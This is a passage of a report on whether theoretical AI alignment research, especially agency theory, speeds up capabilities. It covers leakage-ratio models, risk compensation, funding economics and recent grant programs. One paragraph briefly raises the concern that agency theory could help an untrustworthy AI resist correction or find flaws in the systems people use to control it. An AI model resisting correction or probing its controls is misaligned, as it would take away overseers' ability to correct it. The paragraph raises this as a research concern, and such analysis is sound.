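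Since Demski wrote, AI systems have begun to produce proofs that a computer can check line by line, which catches even convincing mistakes. As far as the public evidence shows, logical induction did not contribute to this improvement, which suggests that withholding the theory would not have delayed it. Demski's concern still applies to questions that no proof checker can settle, such as whether a definition of a safe goal captures what people want. If theory of agency could make AI more reliable on those questions, it would speed up the capability that alignment researchers most need, and companies would want it too.

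## Weighing safety progress against capabilities progress

Almost any research that makes AI safer could also help someone build a more powerful system, so a capabilities spillover isn't enough to condemn a project. The fourth premise of the worry is that the harm from theory of agency is large relative to the safety gain. A few people have proposed simple models for comparing the two, but these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same project.

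### The leakage ratio

In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, Gooen and Shovelain (2015) compare two amounts of unfinished research. G is the amount of capabilities research needed to build a general AI, which could do any intellectual task a person can. F is the amount of safety research needed to build a safe one. In their model, the AI is safe if people finish the safety research first and unsafe if they finish the capabilities research first.

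A project's leakage ratio is the number of units of capabilities research it produces for each unit of safety research. In this model, a project that produces f units of safety research and g units of capabilities research helps only if:

$$\frac{g}{f}<\frac{G}{F}$$

Gooen and Shovelain give an example in which 200 units of capabilities research and 2,000 units of safety research remain, so the threshold is 0.1. They compare three imaginary projects: a rat simulation with a leakage ratio of 0.17, a mathematics paper with 0.09, and technical advocacy for safe AI with 0.07. The mathematics paper and the advocacy pass because their ratios are below the threshold. The rat simulation fails, even though it produces some safety research.

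The rule depends on the ratio of safety research to capabilities research that remains to be done. Suppose the world has 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capabilities research left, a ratio of 10 to one, and the rat simulation produces 10 units of safety research and 1.7 units of capabilities research. That leaves 1,990 units of safety research and 198.3 units of capabilities research, or about 10.04 to one. Later projects will have to make up for the difference.

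The threshold depends entirely on how much more work safety requires than capabilities. Gooen and Shovelain think safety probably requires much more. If it required a hundred times as much, even a project that produced 20 units of safety research for each unit of capabilities research would not meet the threshold. If the two required the same amount of work, any project that produced more safety research than capabilities research would meet it.

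Only research that reaches the people who eventually build general AI counts as leakage, so a paper's ratio depends on who reads it.

### Outrunning everyone else

Gooen and Shovelain's second model is about a group that sets out to finish the safety pile in time. Suppose the group produces s units of safety research a year and leaks l units of capabilities research with each of them. Everyone else produces E units of capabilities research a year and a negligible amount of safety research. The safety pile then lasts F/s years and the capabilities pile lasts G/(E + ls) years, so the group succeeds if:

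$$\frac{F}{s}<\frac{G}{E+ls}$$

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators gives F(E + ls) < Gs, or FE < s(G − lF). As long as l is below G/F, dividing by G − lF gives the output the group needs:

$$s>\frac{(F/G)\,E}{1-l\,(F/G)}$$

If safety takes ten times as much work as capabilities and the group leaks nothing, the group has to produce ten times as much research as all the world's capabilities researchers. A leakage ratio of 0.05 doubles that to 20 times, and a ratio of 0.09 raises it to 100 times. At 0.1, no amount of research is enough. The mathematics paper passed the first test, but a group that did only that kind of research would have almost no chance.

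The same inequality also gives a group's maximum acceptable leakage ratio, G/F − E/s, which is lower for groups that produce less. A group that produces 20 times as much as the capabilities researchers can have a ratio of up to 0.05, while one that produces 12.5 times as much has to stay below 0.02.

Gooen and Shovelain call these numbers "a bit depressing". They look worse given Steiner's rough figures of 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers. If output were proportional to headcount, safety researchers would produce a thousandth as much as capabilities researchers, when they needed to produce at least ten times as much. They would fall far short even if none of their work helped capabilities, so leakage is an odd reason to reject one of their projects.

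### Counting time instead of units

The following check is this report's own. It keeps Gooen and Shovelain's assumption that research proceeds at constant rates, but compares when the two piles run out instead of how much is left in each.

Suppose again that 2,000 units of safety research and 200 units of capabilities research remain, and that each field completes 100 units a year. Capabilities researchers will finish in two years and safety researchers in 20, a gap of 18 years. The rat simulation contributes 10 units of safety research and 1.7 units of capabilities research, so safety researchers would finish in 19.9 years and capabilities researchers in 1.983. The gap narrows by about a month, to 17.917 years, even though the project counts as harmful under the leakage rule.

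In general, if the fields complete r_F units of safety research and r_G units of capabilities research a year, a one-off project saves f/r_F years of safety work and g/r_G years of capabilities work. It narrows the gap if:

$$\frac{g}{f}<\frac{r_G}{r_F}$$

In the example, the threshold is one instead of 0.1. If the world did ten times as much capabilities research as safety research, the threshold would be ten because, as in the crowd argument, a leaked unit would save the larger field so little time.

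The two tests agree when safety and capabilities research are due to be finished on the same day. The leakage rule is the stricter test when safety is behind and the more lenient one when safety is ahead. Suppose 100 units of safety research and 200 units of capabilities research remain, and each field still completes 100 units a year. Safety then has a one-year lead. A project that completes 10 units of safety research and 15 of capabilities research passes the leakage rule, because its ratio of capabilities to safety research is 1.5 and the ratio for the remaining research is 2. But the project cuts safety's lead to 0.95 years.

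The test based on rates is right for a single extra project if everyone else carries on as before and each month gained helps. A month helps if nobody knows exactly how much work remains, or if governments might later slow capabilities research. But if safety research is certain to finish 18 years too late, finishing a month sooner makes no difference.

Gooen and Shovelain's rule is right for a whole program of research. If every safety project leaked as much as the rat simulation, finishing the remaining safety research would produce 340 units of capabilities research. Only 200 units remain before unsafe AI, so it would arrive first however fast the safety work went. A funder who approved such projects one at a time might miss this, because each would narrow the gap between the arrival of unsafe AI and the completion of safety research. Doing the first 117 at once would cut that gap from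 18 years to about 8.3, but unsafe AI would then be four days away instead of two years.

Neither test covers a result that changes how fast other people work, and a theory of learning could do that. If a theory made both fields ten times as fast, the gap would shrink from 18 years to 1.8. Capabilities would still finish first, and people would have less time to respond. AI that does research could speed up capabilities more than safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

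Both tests also treat all safety research as interchangeable. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, noted in a comment on Gooen and Shovelain's paper that some advances have to happen in sequence. In that case, any time saved on the slowest chain of advances brings the finish forward by the same amount, while other work may not bring it forward at all. Theory of agency is more likely to be part of such a chain than testing current models is, so a given amount of it may justify more leakage than the averages suggest.

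### When alignment becomes a capabilities problem

Taylor's main objection was that safety progress and capabilities progress overlap. She saw alignment research as reducing the problem of building a safe AI to an ordinary AI problem. Her example was a proposal by Christiano for getting an AI to do philosophy on people's behalf. If it worked, carrying it out would require only a good enough reinforcement learning method, so every advance in reinforcement learning would help. She expected finding such a reduction to take less work than building general AI, and thought 20 very capable mathematician-philosophers might find one in 20 years.

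In much of their theoretical work, MIRI's researchers first looked for ways to build a safe AI with unlimited computing power, hoping to replace the unlimited computer later with something engineers could build. Taylor expected this first stage to advance capabilities relatively little. The danger would come afterward, because a safe AI would probably require more capabilities research than an unsafe one. Suppose an unsafe AI takes 200 units of capabilities research, and a safe one takes 100 units of theory and 250 units of capabilities research. Developers working toward the safe AI would reach 200 units before 250, and in between, anyone with access to their research could build the unsafe one. Taylor concluded that developers would have to do this last part of the research in secret.

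One author replied that the model could account for this if the safety pile consisted of the theory plus any extra capabilities that a safe AI needs. The author was more worried about the assumption that everything depends on which pile runs out first, and called it "hopefully false". If people have years to correct an AI after they build it, the model isn't very useful.

Taylor's picture is more favorable to theory than the original model. If 100 units of theory and 200 units of capabilities research remain, theorists could leak up to two units of capabilities research for each unit of theory and still finish first. But Taylor's picture also implies that theorists can't make AI safe by themselves, and that the last stretch of the work is mostly capabilities research.

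A similar argument continued in 2026 over whether to make AI models better at skills that alignment researchers need, such as philosophical reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* opposes this because the same weaknesses hold back both alignment and capabilities research, including poor judgment on questions whose answers can't be checked. It adds that three popular claims are hard to reconcile: that this work would be easy, that it overlaps with capabilities, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements in capabilities.

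A critic answered with the example of Ainu, a language with few living speakers. Someone who knew it could make AI models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them much better at debating ethics in general. People can make fast progress on a neglected task because it is neglected, even if most of the skills it requires are common. The same could be true of theory of agency, which companies have mostly neglected.

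The critic was more worried about skills that would help an AI take power but that no company is trying to teach, such as finding flaws in the systems people use to control it. A small group could have a large effect on these skills because nobody else is working on them. Some theory of agency is uncomfortably close to this kind of work. A good account of how an agent can keep its goals while it changes itself might help people design a trustworthy AI, but it might also help an untrustworthy one resist correction. A leakage ratio that counts all capabilities research equally would not distinguish these skills from the ones companies already teach.

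### The technology tree

Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* uses a technology tree to map what leads to what, instead of weighing safety progress against capabilities progress. He told a reader that the tree was largely a reaction to ratios like Gooen and Shovelain's, and to the later plot of possible futures in Shovelain and Kristoffersson's *State space of x risk trajectories*. He wrote that such pictures could summarize his conclusions about research but not the reasoning behind them.

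In Steiner's game, players unlock a technology faster if they have strong connections to its prerequisites. Some players want to unlock as much as possible and others want to make money. The hastiest players head for the nearest superintelligent AI, safe or not, and start building it as soon as someone unlocks it. A player who wants a safe version to come first needs to know what each technology leads to.

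Suppose developers will reach unsafe AI in ten years by trial and error, and nobody can build safe AI without a particular theorem. The theorem would also bring unsafe AI forward by a year, to year nine. If it let people build safe AI by year eight, it would be the only way to avert disaster. If safe AI took until year twelve, the theorem would only bring the disaster forward. The capabilities spillover is one year in both cases. The best argument for theoretical research on agency is that trial and error is not enough for safety, but this argument works only if that research leads to safe AI before unsafe AI arrives.

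Steiner advises a strong player to take the shortest path to a safe AI that stays well away from unsafe ones. He advises a weak player to work out where the dominant approach is heading and do research that gives safe versions of it an advantage. Theorists of agency are weak players because there are so few of them. His advice therefore favors singular learning theory over infra-Bayesianism, even though singular learning theory is more useful to companies.

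To help people imagine side effects, Steiner suggests asking whether others would also want to use the research and how they could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. These questions are easy to answer for patterning but harder for a theorem about which hidden goals a training method can't rule out. Steiner worries more about research that enables a completely new capability than about research that makes existing products 5% better.

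The tree is hard to use because nobody can see much of it. Steiner accepts that people have to rely on rules of thumb, and one reader who had pictured alignment and capabilities as two fuel tanks filling at different speeds still found that picture useful as shorthand. A ratio between the two at least lets people express their disagreements in numbers.

### Safety gains that companies spend on risk

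The discussion so far has assumed that each unit of safety research adds a unit of safety. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways alignment work could increase the risk from AI. Two of them are directly relevant to the fourth premise.

Some alignment work may advance dangerous capabilities more than it advances safeguards, which include laws and better defenses as well as technical research. This is called the relative progress problem, and it is the general form of the worry about spillovers. Four routes have been proposed. Alignment work can make current products more useful, which brings in money for the next generation. It can also produce insights that engineers reuse. For example, a team that extended the amount of text a model can handle wrote that its work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from research on how networks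 work inside. People who want to build more capable AI can present their projects as alignment and take the funding. Finally, warnings about powerful AI can make people want to build it.

Theoretical research can advance capabilities through only some of these routes. A theorem about ideal agents doesn't improve current products, and money for mathematicians' salaries is hard to redirect to a large training run. The likelier routes are reusable insights, as with boosting, and inspiration, as with AIXI and the founding of DeepMind. Guest and his colleagues doubt that either insights or warnings add much, because so many people are already trying to build more capable AI and the public already hears a lot about its power.

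The dangerous valley problem can arise even without capabilities spillovers. A developer gets most of the profit from an AI system but bears only a small part of the damage if the system causes a catastrophe. Suppose that deploying a system would earn a company $10 billion and benefit the public by another $10 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $980 billion. The company gains from deploying it if the chance of catastrophe is below 50%, but the world gains only if the chance is below 2%.

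If the chance of disaster is 60%, the company doesn't deploy the system and no one is harmed. If alignment research then lowers the chance to 10%, the company deploys it, with expected damage of $100 billion and a total benefit of $20 billion. The research has made the world worse off by $80 billion on average. It makes the world better off only if it lowers the chance below 2%. Guest and colleagues note that the same thing can happen earlier, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a model.

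Competition can have a similar effect on companies that would have deployed their systems anyway. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues in which each company trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company reduce risk at the same performance or increase performance at the same risk, and having rivals gives it a strong reason to increase performance. Drivers who take more risks because they have seatbelts similarly lose some of the benefit. In the model, competition can eliminate the breakthrough's safety benefit entirely.

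The exception is a company that has already pushed performance as far as it practically can. It can't trade added safety for more performance, so every improvement in safety lowers the risk. Safety research can therefore help most when companies are careless, while small improvements may achieve nothing when companies are moderately careful. A large enough breakthrough helps in both cases, because it lets the careful companies reach the performance limit too. Under some assumptions, a breakthrough raises the total risk instead, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

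The model leaves out the possibility that safety research moves the limit itself, as a capabilities spillover would. Even careless companies could then advance further, giving up part of the safety gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh that also links lower risk to more competition. In that model, two firms that share the danger of a disaster go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

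Leakage matters more when companies use safety gains to pursue extra performance. If they use four-fifths of every gain this way, each unit of safety research adds only a fifth of a unit of safety in the end, and a project with a leakage ratio of 0.09 has an effective ratio of 0.45. The effect should be strongest for theory that gives developers a better method or a reassuring guarantee. A proof that a popular training method can't rule out hidden goals would give them no safety gain to trade for performance, and might persuade some of them to hold a system back.

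### Why nobody has measured the ratio for theory

Nobody seems to have measured the leakage ratio of any piece of theory. Gooen and Shovelain left their units undefined and did not try to estimate the amount of either safety or capabilities progress. More recent work has not defined a unit of safety progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The model therefore takes its numbers from a forecasting group's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company develops AI at full speed.

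In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from each step to a more capable system, and taking the step sooner doesn't increase that danger. Another part comes from each month that people spend with a dangerous system, and faster progress shortens that time. A spillover does harm in such a model mainly by leaving less time for safety research, so the harm is greater the more a month of that research achieves. If a month achieves little, the spillover does little harm, but the project's own safety research may not be worth much either.

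*Safetywashing* (2024) compared test scores across dozens of AI models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities and training compute. A better score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect a gain in general capabilities rather than in safety specifically. Theoretical research is hard to assess with test scores for a different reason, which is that a new theorem usually doesn't change any.

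*My simple model for alignment vs capability* suggests counting an idea's descendants. The idea gets a point for alignment or for capabilities each time it leads to something that later researchers build on or apply to a real system, and the ratio of the points is the estimate. This is practical, but someone has to decide which side each descendant belongs to. The Google team's paper on agents that predict themselves grew partly out of agent foundations, and its aim of getting AI agents to cooperate could count for either side. The method also gives a minor paper as many points as one that revolutionizes the field, and it works only in hindsight, since an idea like boosting had no applications to count in 1991.

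Logical induction has made no AI system noticeably safer or more capable, so on present evidence its ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress is undefined. Most theory will probably continue to have no noticeable effect on either. The average ratio then depends on a few results that nobody has found yet, and we could learn little about them by surveying past papers.

*Dual useness is a ratio* compares how much sooner a technique brings AI with how much it improves the chance that things go well. People can only guess at both amounts, but they can still compare their guesses. Suppose that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A result that brings powerful AI three days sooner then adds about 0.008 of a point, so it is worth having if its safety benefit lowers the chance by more than about one in 12,000. That is a low threshold for a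 real advance in safety, but it would be ten times as high for someone who thinks a lost year adds ten points.

If a theory has a 1% chance of working, and would bring AI forward by a year if it did, the expected increase in risk is a hundredth of a point. The expected safety benefit is also a hundredth of what success would bring, so the low chance of success doesn't affect whether the benefit outweighs the harm. The theory is worth pursuing if success would lower the risk by more than one point. This seems likely for a theory good enough to guarantee how an AI system will behave, provided that developers use it. But a theory can give companies a useful technique long before it provides a guarantee. If only one in ten theories that brought AI forward by a year also made it safer, that one would have to lower the risk by ten points to offset the harm from all ten. The fourth premise is therefore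 more plausible for research that companies can use in pieces, such as patterning, than for work like infra-Bayesianism, which still lacks an efficient algorithm.

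## What a mixed externality does to the case for funding

A harmful side effect weakens the case for funding a research project, but the project may still be worth funding, just as a road may be worth building despite the traffic noise. Economists' rule for how much to spend on a public good needs only a small change to apply to research that makes AI both safer and more capable.

### How much to spend

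Paul Samuelson published the mathematical form of the rule in 1954. People should keep buying more of a public good until the benefit of the last bit, added up over everyone, equals its cost:

$$\sum_i MB_i = MC$$

MB_i is the most person i would pay for a little more of the good, and MC is the cost of that increase. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, as long as the taxes that fund the good don't distort people's choices.

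Suppose a $1 million grant makes AI slightly safer, and each of the world's eight billion people would pay a tenth of a cent for the improvement. No one would fund the grant alone, but the benefits add up to $8 million. With a loaf of bread, only the person who eats it benefits, so there is only one benefit to count. *Pure and Impure Public Goods* points out that comparing total benefits with cost then gives the same result as an ordinary market.

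Research with a mixed externality needs two more terms. The expected harm from faster capabilities progress, H, belongs with the costs. The ordinary economic value of the spillover, V, such as better products and cheaper services, belongs with the benefits:

$$\sum_i MB_i + V = MC + H$$

Suppose the first $1 million spent on a program of agency theory produces $5 million of safety benefits. Each further million produces $40,000 less than the one before, because the funder picks the best projects first. Without side effects, the best budget is $100 million, since at that point another million produces only $1 million of benefits. If each million also does $2.5 million of expected harm and creates $0.5 million of economic value, the best budget falls to $50 million. Other assumptions give other budgets:

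| Harm per $1 million spent | Economic value per $1 million spent | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100 million |
| $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| $4.5 million | $0.5 million | 0 |
| $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $125 million |

The case for funding disappears only when the harm exceeds the economic value by at least $4 million for every million spent, because then even the best project isn't worth its full cost. A smaller net harm lowers the best budget but may not justify cutting the current one. If the funder has committed only $20 million so far, another million brings $4.2 million of safety and $0.5 million of economic value, at a full cost of $3.5 million.

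The table assumes that harm grows in proportion to spending, but some harm may come all at once. Companies might take up a neglected subject as soon as someone shows that it is promising, and cutting grants afterward would not undo that. Because this kind of harm doesn't depend on the size of the budget, it can be a reason not to start a program but never a reason to halve it. Without side effects, the $100 million program produces $300 million of safety benefits, or $200 million after costs. If starting it causes a one-time harm of $150 million, the best budget is still $100 million, and the net benefit is $50 million. If the one-time harm is $250 million, the program has a net loss of $50 million, and the funder should not start it.

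### Why spillovers usually justify a subsidy

In most fields, economists regard spillovers from research as a reason to spend more on it. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies do too little basic research because nobody can predict what it will lead to, and a company often has no use for what it finds. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that ideas are hard to sell because a buyer can't judge an idea without hearing it, and after hearing it no longer needs to pay. Charging for an idea is also wasteful, because one more person can use it at almost no extra cost.

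In a later essay, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson stood by most of this and concluded that the results of basic research should usually be public. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) extends the argument to applied research, since rivals can copy many improvements without paying for them. It also describes a theory of growth in which ideas become more valuable as they accumulate, because each new idea can be combined with every earlier one, so the 101st adds 100 possible pairs while the 11th adds only 10.

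Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen tried to measure these effects in American companies in 2013. A company's research can help others that work on similar technology, but it can also take customers from companies that sell similar products. They separated the two effects by comparing which companies had similar patents with which sold in the same markets. They estimated that research returned about 21% to the company that paid for it and about 55% to society, after subtracting rivals' losses. In a 2019 update, Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen put the social return at about four times the private one.

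Mohsin (2026) writes in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* that estimates of this return vary wildly with the method and data, and that researchers rarely establish what would have happened without a given grant. But most economists agree that the spillovers are beneficial overall.

Bloom and his colleagues were already studying a mixed externality, since a company's research helped some outsiders and hurt others. But their kind of data could not show the main harm from AI. If a theorem helped five companies train more powerful systems, their sales and share prices would rise, and economists using the usual methods would count this as a benefit. The added risk of a catastrophe would not appear in anyone's accounts unless the catastrophe happened.

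Whether that harm outweighs the economic value depends mostly on the third premise, that faster progress is bad. Suppose advanced AI will add $10 trillion a year to the world's income. Getting it a day sooner is worth about $27 billion. Suppose also that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Losing a day of preparation then causes about 220,000 deaths on average, which outweighs the extra income if a life is worth more than about $125,000. The deaths that earlier AI might prevent could cancel much of this loss. Someone who thinks a lost year adds only a tenth of a percentage point of risk would probably conclude that the spillover is good, and should want a larger budget because of it.

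V and H are both proportional to the size of the spillover. If a theorem brings AI forward by an hour instead of a day, both are 24 times smaller, and the funding decision depends almost entirely on the safety benefit. A funder who thinks the speed-up is tiny therefore doesn't need to decide whether faster progress is good or bad.

### Theory that companies would pay for anyway

There is an argument that funders can mostly avoid the problem of capabilities spillovers. If a theory would make AI more capable, companies have a reason to pay for it themselves, so a grant would mostly replace their money. They have little reason to pay for theory that would only make AI safer. The public-good case for funding is therefore strongest for theory with few capabilities spillovers.

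Some funders already reason this way. In *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, because such work can usually find money elsewhere. The development of muP also fits the argument, since researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI developed it without needing charitable funding.

A result can be very valuable to companies as a group without being worth its cost to any one of them. Suppose a theorem would cost $5 million to find and would be worth $1 million to each of 20 AI companies. The total value is $20 million, yet no company will pay for it alone. The companies could share the cost, but each would do better by letting the others pay. If a philanthropist funds the theorem for the sake of safety, the grant is responsible for the whole capabilities gain. Both the worry about spillovers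 and Nelson and Arrow's reasons for public funding therefore apply fully to this theorem.

Boosting followed this pattern at first. Kearns and Valiant's question was too abstract for a company to expect to profit from the answer, and Schapire answered it as a graduate student at MIT. Freund and Schapire later developed AdaBoost at AT&T's research laboratory, so a company paid for part of the later work. But many other people used the algorithm, and AT&T got little of the value.

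The case for funding therefore holds for results that few companies would use, such as a proof that a certain kind of training can't rule out hidden goals, but it fails for a general theory of how systems learn. To tell which kind a proposal is, a funder can ask whether any company would pay for it now and how many would use the result if the project succeeded. A proposal that no company would fund but every company would use deserves the closest scrutiny. An efficient version of infra-Bayesianism might be an example.

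There may be fewer such proposals in future. If one company had 30% of the market in the example above, the theorem would be worth $6 million to it, so it would pay the $5 million itself. AI also makes theory cheaper. If AI agents could find the theorem for $500,000, any of the 20 companies would gain by paying for it. In both cases the capabilities gain would happen without the philanthropist's money, so the philanthropist would be responsible for less of the harm.

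But a lack of commercial interest isn't evidence of value. Companies also ignore useless theory, so a funder who looked only for work that no company wanted would find a lot of useless work.

### David Manheim's defense of mathematical safety work

In 2023, the AI safety researcher David Manheim defended mathematical work on agents, which many in the field had left for language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done more than anyone to promote agent foundations, thought by then that too little time remained for the work to matter much. Manheim called that conclusion premature at best.

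He pointed out that many experiments on language models investigate problems theorists had identified years earlier, and that theorists' arguments had influenced policy discussions at AI companies. He thought the claim that too little time remained assumed that laws and other safeguards would fail, leaving safety dependent on a complete technical solution within a few years. If safeguards held, people might control systems of roughly human ability for a decade or two, which would give researchers time to develop the mathematics. He doubted that the same methods of control would work on far more intelligent systems.

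Manheim also argued that the work takes little from other safety research, because research on language models was no longer short of money and people who are good at this kind of mathematics are not always suited to running experiments. A reader added that mathematicians need far less money than teams that need engineers and computing power.

Manheim described this work as among the safety research least relevant to capabilities, and therefore low risk. In the adjusted rule, he thinks H is close to zero, so even a modest safety benefit justifies the cost. This describes logical induction well so far.

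Another reader disagreed. This reader had often come close to ideas that seemed useful for capabilities while thinking about agent foundations, and had kept several of them private for more than a year. The reader also noted that planning, search and reinforcement learning, all central to AI, have long been part of the theory of agents. It is hard to tell in advance whether studying the limits of planning will help someone build a better planner.

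Manheim's claim is also only about the typical project. A funder with a hundred projects might find that 99 have no effect on capabilities and that the remaining one does more harm than the 99 do good. Manheim's case would still hold if the funder could recognize the exception before publication.

His point about money has become stronger since 2023, because funders now have much more to spend on safety research. But mathematicians can now use AI systems to do much of the work, so the most ambitious theory may no longer be cheap. When a reader raised this possibility, Manheim replied that AI able to do such mathematics would probably help capabilities at least as much as safety, and he counted it as a net loss.

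### Budgets, projects and publication

A funder who worries about spillovers can spend less, choose different projects, or ask researchers to publish less. These decisions have different effects, and the best choice for one depends on the others. People often argue as if they were the same decision, so that anyone who sees a danger must want to cut the budget.

Suppose a fully published project is worth 10 units after subtracting research costs, but its spillover does 6 units of harm. Its net value is 4. A closed project that costs the same is worth only 5 units because few people can use its results, but it does only 0.5 units of harm. Its net value is 4.5, so the closed project is better.

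Suppose secrecy removes a further 1 unit of value, perhaps because outsiders can't find the researchers' mistakes. The closed project's net value falls to 3.5, below the open project's 4. Both are still worth funding. If the funder instead halved the open project because of the danger, and its benefit and harm both fell by half, its net value would be only 2.

| Choice | Benefit | Harm from spillover | Cost of secrecy | Net value |
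|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open project | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Closed project, ignoring the cost of secrecy | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Closed project, counting the cost of secrecy | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Half of the open project | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The ranking of the open and closed projects depends on small differences. The closed project ranks higher only if the further losses from secrecy are below half a unit, and if the open project's harm were 5 instead of 6, the open project would rank higher even with no such losses. Nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely. Choosing a different subject may be more reliable. An open project worth 8 with a harm of 2 would have a net value of 6, higher than any option in the table, and it would need no secrecy.

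Frischmann and Ramello describe the traditional remedy for externalities, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed about a century ago. Governments tax activities that harm outsiders and subsidize those that help them, at rates that match the effects. Research with a mixed externality seems to call for both a subsidy and a tax, but they don't have to apply to the same people. Governments could subsidize the theorist, who produces the understanding, and tax a company that creates the danger by using it to build or deploy a risky system.

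If companies had to pay for all the danger they created, through a tax or strict liability backed by insurance, they would use a new theorem to build a more powerful system only when the benefits outweighed the danger. Funders could then largely ignore spillovers and pay for whatever theory did the most for safety. But no government charges companies anything close to the full cost of the danger, and no company could pay compensation for human extinction. Funders therefore have to consider what companies are likely to do with a result. Cutting grants for theory is a crude substitute for regulating the companies, because it also removes the theory's safety benefit.

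### The Resolution grant

The largest recent grant for alignment theory went to Resolution, the nonprofit that Murfet and other Timaeus researchers joined. In August 2026, Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a major philanthropic funder of AI safety. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The money will pay for a large staff, AI systems that help with proofs, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs.

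Resolution justifies the grant by arguing that AI companies are moving very fast and have far more money than nonprofits. It thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that AI systems can now make real progress on theory. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It is Resolution's only initial funder, although Resolution hopes to add others.

The conditions on the last $52 million concern whether Resolution can use the money well, and the announcement mentions none about side effects. A funder who wanted such a condition could release part of a grant only after reviewing what the first part had produced and who was using it. That would suit a large program of theory, since its capabilities spillovers are easier to judge once there are results. The review would also take time, and Resolution believes time is short.

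The grant is a big change from the previous year, when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for 21 areas of technical safety research, a quarter of what Resolution alone has now received. In the detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy set a high bar for research on the nature of agency. It explained that the subject had attracted people out of proportion to how much progress they could make, and that it might lack the expertise to recognize good proposals. It did not give capabilities spillovers as a reason.

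Open Philanthropy was more welcoming to theory about why neural networks generalize as they do, and suggested studying how real deep learning differs from the idealized version in singular learning theory. Applicants had to show that their theory could apply to systems such as language models and check its claims against real networks. The funder preferred wholly new approaches to superintelligence that had some chance of matching the computing efficiency of current methods.

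These are sensible ways to avoid paying for useless theory, but they also favor theory that companies could use soonest. In the adjusted rule, they raise both the safety benefit and the harm. A funder who applies them without considering capabilities will tend to choose projects with larger spillovers.

### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that began in 2025. The institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The funders include government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies, and AI companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition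 to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026. The government expected a second round at the time, but the institute now says a similar program is unlikely in 2026.

OpenAI's contribution shows that a company will sometimes pay for alignment research whose benefits it has to share. The company may want safer AI for everyone, expect to use the results in its products, or value the publicity. The size of the contribution isn't enough to tell these motives apart.

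When the UK government launched the project, it said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption" and help Britain compete. It counted wider use of AI as a benefit, which is part of V in the adjusted rule. But if safety research persuades people to adopt systems that are still dangerous, some of that wider use counts toward H.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists five criteria for the first stage: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to practical results, and whether the team can carry it out. None concerns whether the research could advance AI capabilities. Each funder may apply its own criteria in the final stage, so some may check for this privately.

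Such a check would be useful, because companies would also like answers to some of the questions in the project's research agenda. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* invites work on why some learning rates and batch sizes do better than others, how momentum affects training, and what determines how quickly models improve as they grow. The institute reasons that developers who understood training could steer a model away from deception before it finished learning. But developers could also use the same answers to train a better model for less money.

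The agenda also includes the problem of making agents of the kind Kosoy studies run on real hardware. A solution would be a set of hypotheses that lets an agent plan ideally, and lets researchers calculate how well it learns, without the computation becoming unmanageable as descriptions get longer. This would let researchers apply safety guarantees to systems that someone could build, but it would also remove the main obstacle that has kept this theory from helping capabilities.

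The UK AI Security Institute has left room to deal with sensitive results. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it told applicants that it would decide on publication restrictions case by case, depending on the type of project and who was funding it. It mentioned commercial and sensitive information as possible concerns for projects with venture capital.

### Published rules against capabilities research

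A few funders have published rules that exclude some capabilities research. The clearest come from a 2026 call for research on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes the call, which offered grants of up to $1 million. The foundation ran it with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and a British government research agency. Each applicant had to identify a failure of markets, coordination or incentives that made companies unlikely to solve the problem the applicant proposed to study.

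The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* rules out work that mainly makes AI agents more capable, including work that makes them better at cooperating in general, unless it has a clear safety motivation. A proposal is out of scope "regardless of framing" if its main result is a system that performs a task better and the safety analysis is an afterthought. This rule responds directly to people who present capabilities research as safety work.

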